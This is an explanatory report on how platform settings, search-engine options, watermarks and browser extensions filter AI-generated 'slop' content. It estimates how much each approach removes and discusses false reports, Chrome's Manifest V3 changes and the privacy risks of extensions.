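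"Not interested" may fail for a different reason. The experiments tested its effect on particular topics, but AI-generated videos can be about any topic. A viewer who rejects 40 AI-generated cat melodramas may get fewer cat videos, including real ones, and still be shown AI-generated history videos. Nobody seems to have tested whether YouTube's system can learn to avoid AI-generated videos in general.

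Other settings are cruder. Stegner (2026), in *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps*, recommends keeping watch history on, deleting unwanted views from it, reacting to videos you like and locking the account. Deleting views worked fairly well in both experiments. MacRumors reports that YouTube has also begun to offer signed-in US viewers a feed built from a typed request. A viewer could ask it for human-made videos, but YouTube would still have to identify them.

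Since April 2026, YouTube has also let anyone set a daily Shorts limit of zero minutes. EMARKETER's *YouTube adds an off switch for Shorts, its biggest growth engine* says the setting hides Shorts from the Shorts tab and the home feed, but only in the phone and tablet apps. Clips can still appear in the Subscriptions feed, according to Android Authority's *Finally! YouTube now lets you turn off Shorts with a clever trick*. The limit hides human work too. In Kapwing's test feed, it would have hidden almost four other clips for each piece of slop.

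### TikTok and Pinterest

TikTok has gone further than YouTube. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a test of a control that lets users see more or less AI content in their For You feed. The control is in "Manage topics", the menu where users already choose how often they see subjects such as dance or sport. The company says the setting is meant to tailor the feed, not remove AI content entirely. TikTok (2026) still described the control as a test in March.

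The control depends on TikTok identifying AI videos correctly. Creators must label realistic AI content, and TikTok adds labels when its detection models flag a video or when the file carries C2PA metadata. These methods had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. But a label can disappear when someone downloads a clip, edits it elsewhere and uploads it again. TikTok therefore said it would add an invisible watermark, which only TikTok can read, to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with C2PA metadata. Videos made with other tools and uploaded without that metadata would not get the watermark.

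Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reports that TikTok also planned to test detection of accounts that post AI spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. This could catch more spam than checking videos one by one, because posting 50 near-identical videos a week is suspicious even when each video looks plausible.

No published test seems to have measured how much the AI control changes a feed. The closest evidence concerns TikTok's older "Not Interested" button. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the mobile app on simulated phones and trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that several accounts started with the same history and differed only in what they did next. Some skipped every video on the topic, while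 others watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested".

Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed, and "Not Interested" usually worked better, but users may have trouble finding it because it sits in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video. When accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again, many soon had feeds dominated by it, especially for cooking and fitness. This could matter for AI content, because viewers who watch an odd clip closely to work out whether it is real may be signaling interest to TikTok.

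Pinterest, an image-collecting site, added a similar control in October 2025. Users can ask to see fewer AI images in categories where such images are common, such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor. Pinterest identifies AI images using file metadata and its own classifiers. In November 2026 it added a setting that lets parents limit AI content in teenagers' recommendations, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*.

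Many platforms lack the labels that filters need. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written rules, found 14 platforms that require or ask creators to disclose AI content. Only eight of them, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, also supply a labelling system.

### Search engines: hiding summaries and filtering results

A searcher may want to hide the AI-written summary above the links, the AI-generated pages and images among the results, or both. Hiding the summary is easy because the search engine itself adds it to the page.

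In May 2024, Google added a "Web" tab that shows only text links, without the AI Overview or the other boxes around them. Searchers have to choose it each time, unless they set their browser to add a short code to every search address. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets users choose how often its AI summaries appear, including never.

Hiding summaries probably helps human authors, since people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment clicked on other websites more often when the summaries were hidden. But the Web tab doesn't remove AI-written pages from the links. If Ahrefs' sample is typical, roughly one link in ten would still lead to a page with at least 80 percent AI text.

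In July 2025 DuckDuckGo added an option to hide AI-generated images, using lists of AI image sites that volunteers maintain by hand. The company said the filter would greatly reduce such images but would not catch them all. Because the filter works by site, it misses AI images on ordinary blogs and hides any human-made images on listed sites.

Kagi, a small search engine that charges a subscription, introduced a system called SlopStop in November 2025. Users report results that they think are AI slop, and Kagi checks the reports before acting. It treats three kinds of material differently:

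- It flags an individual AI-generated page but doesn't push down the rest of a site that also publishes human work.
- It ranks a whole site lower if the site publishes mostly AI-generated pages.
- It labels AI images and videos and ranks them lower, and users can filter them out.

Distinguishing between a page and a site protects a newspaper that runs one AI-written article. A site-wide penalty can still hurt genuine work on a mostly AI-generated site, as Google's August 2026 spam update did.

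SlopStop is slow because someone has to find a page, report it and wait for a decision. SE Ranking's 20 experimental sites lost most of their rankings after about three months, so a slow decision could come after a site has had most of its visitors. Kagi's small number of users also limits how much of the web they can report on.

### What a filter can see

Even a setting that hid every labelled item would leave a lot of AI content in a feed. Let *a* be the AI share of a feed and *c* the share of AI items that the platform has identified. If the filter removes all the identified items and nothing else, the AI share of what remains is

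*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that between 20 and 50 percent of synthetic posts on sensitive subjects carried a label or other visible disclosure, depending on the platform. The table applies that range to Kapwing's two test feeds, along with a hopeful figure of 90 percent:

| Share of AI items identified | YouTube feed, 20.8% before filtering | TikTok feed, 58.8% before filtering |
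|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.4% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 12.5% |

If labels identified half of the AI clips and a filter removed them, two in five clips on the new TikTok account would still be AI-generated. This assumes that the platform replaces the removed clips with the same mix and that no human clips are wrongly labelled as AI. Labels may also be more or less common on other subjects than on sensitive ones.

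Platforms can identify more AI-generated content if AI tools mark their output. C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin, helps only while it stays with the file, and an uploader can strip it. A platform could show only videos whose metadata proves that they came from a camera. That would remove nearly all AI content, but also nearly all human content, because most cameras and editing programs still don't write this metadata.

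A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture, sound or text. Google adds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to the output of Veo and its other generators. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes and a second detects them. Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, filters and compression. The text version works less well on factual answers because they leave little choice of words. Like other text watermarks, it is also much harder to detect after a thorough rewrite or a translation.

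Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, as far as this is technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-generated or altered. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

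The European Commission had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several techniques, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single one was good enough. For the same reason, TikTok added watermarks to files that already had metadata.

Marking would raise *c* in the formula, but some makers will avoid it, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. The duty covers only marking, so a platform that reads the marks doesn't have to let users filter by them.

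### Should platforms have to offer an off switch?

Some users want YouTube to let them hide AI videos. BGR's *YouTube Will Now Label AI Slop Videos* quotes a viewer who thought that subscribers to YouTube Premium, the paid version without ads, should at least have that choice. Fairplay asked for a switch for parents in its April 2026 letter. A law could require such a switch. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a comparable requirement that very large platforms offer at least one way of ranking recommendations that doesn't use a profile of the user.

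One argument for legally requiring platforms to offer a filter is user choice. In the CNET survey, only 21 percent of US social media users wanted a total ban on AI-generated content, and a filter would let them hide it without removing it for everyone else. A basic version would also be cheap to build. *Weedout for YouTube* (Mandrysz, 2026) describes a $1.99 browser extension that already hides videos carrying YouTube's AI label, so YouTube could do the same with its own data. Supporters can add that YouTube has had labels since 2024 and still hasn't offered a filter, perhaps because it also earns advertising income from AI videos.

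The objections mostly concern what the switch would hide. Under YouTube's rules, a human-made documentary needs a label if it includes one realistic AI-generated scene, such as a reconstruction of a Roman street. The switch would then hide the whole film but leave badly made human videos visible. If the law defined AI content more broadly, to include AI-written scripts, platforms would have no reliable way to detect them.

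A switch would also change creators' incentives. If 30 percent of a channel's viewers turned AI content off, a creator who disclosed AI use would lose that 30 percent, while one who hid it and had an even chance of being caught would lose 15 percent on average. At present, disclosure does not reduce a creator's recommendations. Labels now work partly because they don't hurt creators, so a switch could make them less common just as more people rely on them. Platforms could respond with better detection and heavier penalties, but a human creator whose work was mislabeled would also lose 30 percent of the audience.

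Viewers might also trust the switch too much. If they believe everything left in the feed is human-made, an unlabelled deepfake becomes more convincing. A setting called "Hide videos labelled as AI" would mislead people less than one called "No AI".

Finally, few people may use a filter. In Liu and colleagues' survey of US adults who use YouTube, 44 percent didn't know about the "Not interested" button, and only 35 percent knew about "Don't recommend channel". But Mozilla's volunteers gave about twice as much feedback when they had a one-click button in front of them, at least once the researchers left out the heaviest users. A filter that is hard to find would do little for human creators competing with AI content, even if it worked perfectly.

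The case for a requirement is strongest for children's accounts, where a parent makes the choice and hiding a good video by mistake does less harm. Pinterest's new setting shows that a platform can offer this. But on YouTube, a switch that relied on the current disclosure rule would miss most AI cartoons, so YouTube would first have to extend the rule to animation, as Fairplay has asked.

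## Browser extensions and blocklists

People who want a stronger filter than the platforms offer can install a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a browser such as Chrome or Firefox and can change the pages its user opens. Volunteers and small developers have written many that hide AI-generated content. When YouTube sends a page of thumbnails, for example, the extension checks each one against a rule and removes or covers those that match. This doesn't change YouTube's recommendations, so the extension has to keep hiding similar videos.

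Browser extensions and blocklists differ mainly in what they filter by, which can be a page's date, its website, the channel behind a video, other users' votes, the platform's own AI label or an AI detector's result.

### Filtering by date

Slop Evader, made by the artist and researcher Tega Brain, limits web searches to material published before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Slop Evader*, Brain argues that people find it increasingly hard to tell media that document the real world from machine-made media.

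The extension adds a code to the address of each Google search that sets a latest date for results. Anyone can do the same with Google's own search operators, and Brain calls the extension "just a convenience", according to Briefly's *This extension limits Google searches to the pre-ChatGPT era*. It works only with search engines that allow strict date filtering. Brain dropped DuckDuckGo in May 2026 because it doesn't, according to the *Slop Evader version history*.

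404 Media called Slop Evader, which filters search results by date, "a scorched earth approach" that all but guarantees slop-free searches, according to Slashdot's *Browser Extension 'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*. In Firefox Add-ons' *Reviews for Slop Evader*, however, one user says that AI articles with no date occasionally get through, and another still saw AI pictures in image search. Few web pages carry a publication date, so the filter must often rely on Google's estimate of a page's age.

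The date limit also hides everything people have written since 2022. Someone with a phone released in 2025 will find no repair guide for it. Human authors publishing now lose visits from people who use the limit, just as content farms do.

### Filtering by website

The Huge AI Blocklist is a hand-picked list of more than 1,000 websites that carry AI-generated images, made to clean up image searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo (laylavish, 2023, *uBlockOrigin & uBlacklist Huge AI Blocklist*). Users load it into one of two browser extensions. uBlock Origin, a general content blocker, hides matching results but leaves gaps in the grid of pictures. uBlacklist removes listed sites from search results altogether, but if it removes too many pictures from one page of Google Images, the user can't scroll down to load more.

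The list works badly on sites that carry both human and AI work. The author puts DeviantArt, ArtStation and stock-photo sites on a separate "nuclear" list that users can switch on or off. Suppose an image search returns 100 pictures. Ten come from sites with only AI images, 30 from mixed sites where a third of the images are AI-generated, and 60 from sites with no AI images. The main list removes the 10 pictures from the AI-only sites and leaves the 10 AI pictures from the mixed sites. Adding the nuclear list removes those too, but it also hides 20 human pictures. Users can restore a particular site by adding a line to their settings.

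Keyword filters cause similar errors. The author took them out of the main list and made them optional because they ignore context. A rule that hides every result with "AI" in its title would also hide a newspaper article about AI regulation.

A site list also can't distinguish sites that disclose their use of AI from sites that don't. After *AI Blocklist blocks AI-generated images from image search engines* (Brinkmann, 2024) recommended the list, one reader objected that he didn't mind AI images as long as the site identified them.

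### Filtering by channel or by vote

A list of websites can't separate slop from human work on YouTube, because both are on the same domain. The YouTube tools therefore list channels or individual videos.

AiBlock for YouTube downloads a shared list of channels and hides their videos or marks them with a warning. Users can submit a channel with one of its videos as evidence, according to Chrome Web Store's *AiBlock for YouTube* page. When the extension covers a video in the sidebar, it leaves one corner clear so the user can still open YouTube's menu and press "Not interested". A smaller Firefox tool, AI Block for YouTube, downloads its list from a public text file every four hours. User reports go to a public page for someone to verify by hand, according to Firefox Add-ons' *AI Block for YouTube*.

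ByeAI users can flag individual videos for an AI voice, thumbnail, script, avatar or music, and each flag is weighted by the user's reputation score. Once enough independent users have flagged a video, ByeAI hides it for everyone who has the extension, according to Chrome Web Store's *ByeAI* page. Users can also set their own threshold. SlopBlock works similarly but puts warning icons on thumbnails, according to Chrome Web Store's *SlopBlock* page.

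Votes build up slowly for all but the most popular videos. ByeAI had 7,000 users in late November 2026. If each watched 332 short videos a day, the average in the *SILC* study of TikTok users, and always in a browser with ByeAI installed, they would account for about 2.3 million of the 200 billion daily views on YouTube Shorts, or 12 in every million. A clip with a million views would get about 12 of them from ByeAI users. If one in ten of those viewers flagged it, the clip would have about one flag, and it would need more than four million views to collect five.

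With a channel blocklist, one report covers everything the channel uploads afterwards, but the list also hides human-made videos from channels that sometimes use AI.

The lists also define slop differently. Nikoboi's *YouTube DeSlop* blocks channels that post fully AI-generated videos and channels that teach people to make them, even if a person presents the lessons on camera. ByeAI's categories would let users flag a film that a person shot and edited if its thumbnail came from an image generator. Volunteers will probably disagree about many channels, as the editors in Shaib and colleagues' study did about texts.

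### Filtering by platform label

Some tools hide only videos that carry YouTube's own AI label. One is Weedout, the Safari extension that showed how easily YouTube could build a filter. It can also skip labelled Shorts, or dim labelled videos so that users can check its choices before they trust it. Mandrysz says relying on the label means "no false accusations" and that unlabelled slop is out of scope for now.

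AI Slop Blocker also hides videos disclosed as AI-generated and, in Google Search, the AI Overviews, according to Unslop's *uBlock Origin AI Blocklists vs a Dedicated Extension (2026)*. Unslop makes a competing tool that covers YouTube and Facebook. Its tool checks for the disclosure label and for keywords and hashtags in the text around each video. It matches whole words, so a rule against "AI" doesn't hide videos about Dubai. The company acknowledges that undisclosed AI videos can get through if the surrounding text contains no matching words.

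Tools that rely on YouTube's label also inherit its mistakes, such as hiding a human-made documentary that discloses one AI-generated scene.

### Filtering by detector

Some extensions run each item through an AI detector. Pangram AI Detection labels posts on X, LinkedIn, Substack, Reddit and Medium as "Human", "AI-Assisted" or "AI". Its maker, Pangram, also built the detectors that supplied much of the evidence on web text. The Chrome Web Store listed 20,000 users for the extension in November 2026.

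Pangram's extension labels posts without hiding them, but its data show how much a strict filter would remove. About 41 percent of the longer posts its users saw on LinkedIn were probably fully AI-generated, as were a third on X and a tenth on Reddit and Substack, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam*. These users, like those of GPTZero's extension, may not be typical.

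In November 2026 Pangram added detection of AI images and video. Kasahara (2026), in *Introducing Pangram Image 1.0*, reports 99.96 percent accuracy in a test where 12 generators each made close copies of 100 real photographs. On an academic collection of videos of people talking, Pangram's video detector scored 98.7 percent, 29 points above the next best detector. Both results come from the company's own tests. The extension's store page doesn't list YouTube or TikTok among the feeds it scans.

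Another tool, Slop Squash, combines a detector with user reports and stores each verdict, so everyone gets the same result for a post it has already checked. It flags posts for free, but hiding them automatically costs $3 a month or a one-time payment of $39, according to the *Slop Squash* page on Firefox Add-ons.

*Automatically detecting AI text in my browser* (Goedecke, 2026) describes the developer's Chrome extension, Deckard, which marks suspected AI text. It uses a small detector that runs on the user's own Mac, because Goedecke didn't want to send everything his browser displayed to an outside company. He tested eight small detectors on a mixture of existing text collections. The one he chose caught 52 percent of texts that involved AI and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of human ones. The other seven caught 19 to 56 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 to 3.0 percent.

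Goedecke thinks this is good enough for a reader who understands the limits. A few flagged passages are enough to make someone suspicious of an article, but he warns against treating a single flag as proof. Errors matter more when a tool hides posts automatically, because the reader never sees the post and can't judge whether the detector was wrong.

Labels can also change how people read. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins writes that during a week of using Pangram's extension, he stopped reading and replying to posts and looked at the labels instead. This is one person's experience, but Rutgers University researchers are running a study in which volunteers see Pangram's verdicts on their X and LinkedIn feeds, according to the Chrome Web Store page for *Social AI Feed Detector*.

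### How many people use these tools

Most of the tools have between a few and a few thousand users, though the numbers are growing. The table also includes Channel Blocker, a general YouTube tool that hides the channels its user chooses.

| Tool | Rule | Users | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Blocker | The user's own list | 100,000 | November 2026 |
| Pangram AI Detection | Detector | 20,000 | November 2026 |
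| Slop Evader, on Chrome | Date | about 10,000 | June 2026 |
| AiBlock for YouTube | Shared channel list | 9,000 | June 2026 |
| ByeAI | Votes | 7,000 | November 2026 |
| Slop Evader, on Firefox | Date | 4,715 | July 2026 |
| AI Slop Blocker | YouTube's label | about 430 | 2026 |
| SlopBlock | Votes | 118 | June 2026 |
| YouTube DeSlop | Channel list | 82 | May 2026 |
| AI Block for YouTube | Channel list | 7 | May 2026 |

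Most of these counts come from the browser stores, including those for Channel Blocker, SlopBlock and Slop Evader on Firefox. Slop Evader's Chrome figure comes from ExtScope's *Slop Evader* page, and AI Slop Blocker's comes from Unslop. ByeAI had only 254 users in December 2025. AiBlock gained about 5,000 users in the 30 days to early June 2026, according to ExtScope's *AiBlock for YouTube* page.

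These tools have far fewer users than the platforms. Slop Evader has roughly 15,000 users, or about six for every million of the more than 2.5 billion people who see Google's AI Overviews each month. If AiBlock's 9,000 users each watched 332 Shorts a day, they would account for about 15 of every million views. Even if AiBlock hid all of a slop channel's videos from them, a channel earning $1 per 1,000 views would lose only about 1.5 cents per million views. At this scale, the tools can improve their users' feeds, but they can't make slop unprofitable or return a noticeable audience to human creators.

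### What a filter does to one feed

Of the first 500 clips YouTube showed Kapwing's new account, 104 were slop. If a tool hid 40 percent of slop and wrongly hid 3 percent of everything else (both rates are illustrative), it would remove 42 slop clips and 12 others. Slop would then make up 62 of the remaining 446 clips, or 14 percent, down from 20.8 percent.

In general, let *a* be the share of slop before filtering, *c* the share of slop that the tool catches and *f* the share of other clips that it wrongly hides. The share of slop among the clips that remain is

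*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

This is the same calculation as for platform labels, except that it also accounts for wrongly hidden clips. The table shows the results for Kapwing's YouTube and TikTok feeds. The middle row uses the error rates of Goedecke's text detector, but a video filter could do better or worse.

| Tool | Slop caught | Other clips wrongly hidden | Slop left in YouTube feed (20.8% before) | Slop left in TikTok feed (58.8% before) |
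|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate filter (invented) | 40% | 3% | 14.0% | 46.9% |
| Goedecke's detector | 52% | 2.7% | 11.4% | 41.1% |
| Strict filter (invented) | 70% | 10% | 8.0% | 32.2% |

The strict filter removes the most slop, but it also hides 40 other clips in the YouTube feed, while the moderate filter hides 12. Some of those clips will be human-made junk that the viewer wouldn't miss.

Filters look worse in a feed with little slop. At GPTZero's rate for YouTube, about 5 percent, a feed of 500 clips would contain 25 AI clips. The moderate filter would hide 10 of them and 14 of the 475 human clips. It would cut the AI share to about 3 percent but hide more human work than AI work.

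No published test seems to have measured how much slop any of the YouTube extensions catches or how often it wrongly hides other clips. A hand-checked channel list may wrongly hide far fewer than 3 percent of other clips, but it may also catch far less than 40 percent of slop.

### Lists that lag and votes that cheat

Slop producers can open new channels faster than volunteers can report them, and even YouTube couldn't keep up after its purge in early 2026. Lauren Weinstein, writing to the Privacy Forum mailing list, described similar AI videos on "ostensibly different channels". Finding the channels is the slow part. Once someone reports a channel or site, users get the update quickly, since uBlock Origin refreshes its lists daily and uBlacklist can do so every hour.

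A short blocklist can cover very large channels, such as the 278 trending slop channels that Kapwing counted, but it is likely to miss the many smaller ones.

AiBlock's developer has added an option that hides a channel as soon as someone reports it, before the list's maintainers review the report. This hides AI channels sooner, but a single false report can also hide a human creator from everyone who uses the option until the maintainers reject it.

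False reports could also be deliberate. Rivals have a motive, because a history channel, for example, gains if a list hides its competitors. In *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one participant worried that an AI agent could submit human websites for blocking. Others doubted that anyone could maintain such a list impartially and without censorship.

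The developers have some defences against false reports. ByeAI weights flags by reputation, so flags from a batch of new accounts should count for little, although an attacker could build a good reputation first by flagging obvious slop. AiBlock asks for a video as evidence and blocks duplicate submissions, and its error messages mention bans and limits on how often someone can report. Manual checking, as in AI Block for YouTube, is the strongest protection, but the delay grows with the number of reports.

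One participant in the forum discussion suggested ignoring recommendations and watching only the Subscriptions tab. This avoids nearly all slop without a blocklist if the viewer follows only human creators. It also hides every creator the viewer doesn't already know, which hurts new human creators most.

### Redesigns and Chrome's new rules

An extension finds a video's title and channel at particular places in the page's code. When YouTube reorganises its pages, those places move, and the filter can stop working without warning. Unslop warns that users of uBlock Origin lists may not notice the failure until the slop returns.

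AiBlock has needed repeated repairs, according to its release notes. Over several versions, its developer added support for a new channel-page layout, new channel cards in search results and a new format for Shorts. He also fixed a fault that let through channels whose names contained letters such as the Polish "ł". Another fault could replace the stored channel list with an empty one when the network failed. The Huge AI Blocklist's author at one point told people to use uBlacklist because the uBlock Origin rules no longer picked out the right parts of the page.

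Google has also changed what extensions can do in Chrome. Each extension includes a manifest, a file that states its abilities. Under the old rules, Manifest V2, a blocker could examine each request the browser made and stop it. Manifest V3 requires the blocker to give the browser a set of rules in advance, and it bars extensions from running code fetched from a server (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025, *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*). Google aimed to stop extensions from reading sensitive traffic and from hiding harmful code from its reviewers.

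Chrome disabled the old extensions, including uBlock Origin, for all users in July 2025, and its store removed the last of them on 31 August 2026, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. uBlock Origin's developer now recommends Firefox on both computers and Android phones (gorhill, *uBlock Origin*). Microsoft (2026) plans to complete the same change for ordinary users of its Edge browser by the end of the year, and says that 95 percent of the most popular old-style extensions on its store have already moved to the new format.

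People can still block content in Chrome, but less effectively, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* (2026). uBlock Origin Lite, the reduced version of uBlock Origin that works in Chrome, can't update custom lists automatically. To update another list, *Stevos GenAI Blocklist*, users have to delete the old rules and import the new ones each time, according to its instructions. This is a serious drawback for a list of slop sites, which needs recent additions to be useful.

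The new rules affect the YouTube tools much less. AiBlock and the Chrome version of Slop Evader already use Manifest V3, which still lets an extension download data such as a list of channel names. The developer of AI Block for YouTube likewise notes that its remote blocklist is plain text, not code.

### Phones and televisions

A browser extension can't change what appears in a separate app. *This free YouTube Music extension is the block feature* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a tool that skips unwanted artists on YouTube Music's website but can't affect the official Android and iPhone apps. The same limit applies to the YouTube and TikTok apps on phones, and to the YouTube app on a television.

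Phone users can run some of these tools if they use a browser instead of the apps. uBlock Origin and Slop Evader run in Firefox for Android, and uBlacklist runs in Safari on iPhones and iPads, which covers web and image searches. Many of the YouTube tools lack phone versions. Unslop works only in Chrome and related desktop browsers, Weedout works only on Macs, and *Slopblock*, another Firefox tool, still had mobile support on its to-do list. *Slopblock* had 41 users in August 2026, and its developer, Forj, calls it "a bandaid on a gunshot wound".

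Households can also filter their whole network with the Pi-hole version of the Huge AI Blocklist. Pi-hole is a program that stops devices on a home network, including phones and televisions, from connecting to listed sites. It can block only whole websites, so it could block an AI image site but not a single slop channel on YouTube. All of these tools would do almost nothing for parents who want to protect a child using the YouTube Kids app on a tablet.

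### What an extension can read

To hide part of a page, an extension must be able to read it. With permission for every website, it can also read email, online banking and chatbot conversations. Volunteers in the Rutgers study agreed to more limited data collection. Their extension sends the text of posts in their feeds to Pangram and records the posters' names and the number of likes and replies in a university database. A dishonest extension could collect much more without asking.

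Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 extensions that appeared in the Chrome Web Store between 1 January and 15 September 2025 and had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, or 2.8 percent of the sample. They analysed these together with 187 from earlier public reports, and 29 of the 341 posed as generative AI tools. Some of these sent users' data to attackers or redirected their searches. The examples they name are mostly fake chatbots, search tools and photo editors, so the 2.8 percent may not apply to tools that hide AI content.

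Extensions that posed as ad blockers are a closer comparison. In June 2026, *Bu Eklentiler Başınıza İş Açar! Reklamsız Video İçin Bilginizi Vermeyin*, an article on the Turkish software site Tamindir, warned that hackers were targeting people who wanted ad blockers and that chatbot users were at particular risk.

An honest extension can also turn harmful later. Seetharam and colleagues cite The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose owner sold it to a new developer, who added malicious code in an update. In other cases, attackers have tricked developers into giving up their accounts and used them to send malicious updates to existing users. Many of the AI filters have a single maintainer who works on them in their spare time, so a sale or a stolen password is a realistic risk.

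Developers of these tools say they collect little or nothing. Weedout and Unslop do all their work on the user's computer. AiBlock's developer stopped its menu from loading fonts from Google's servers, so opening it no longer contacts an outside company. Slop Squash has a mode that sends nothing to its servers. Pangram says in the Chrome Web Store that its extension handles website content, which it needs to check. These statements come from the developers, and a store listing is no guarantee, since the same store had accepted all the extensions in Seetharam and colleagues' sample.

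Users can check which sites an extension can read, because the browser lists them and enforces that list. AI Block for YouTube asks for access to YouTube, its own website, two GitHub addresses and the user's browser tabs. A detector that checks any page needs access to every site. A filter that does only one job on one site can do far less damage if a malicious owner takes it over.
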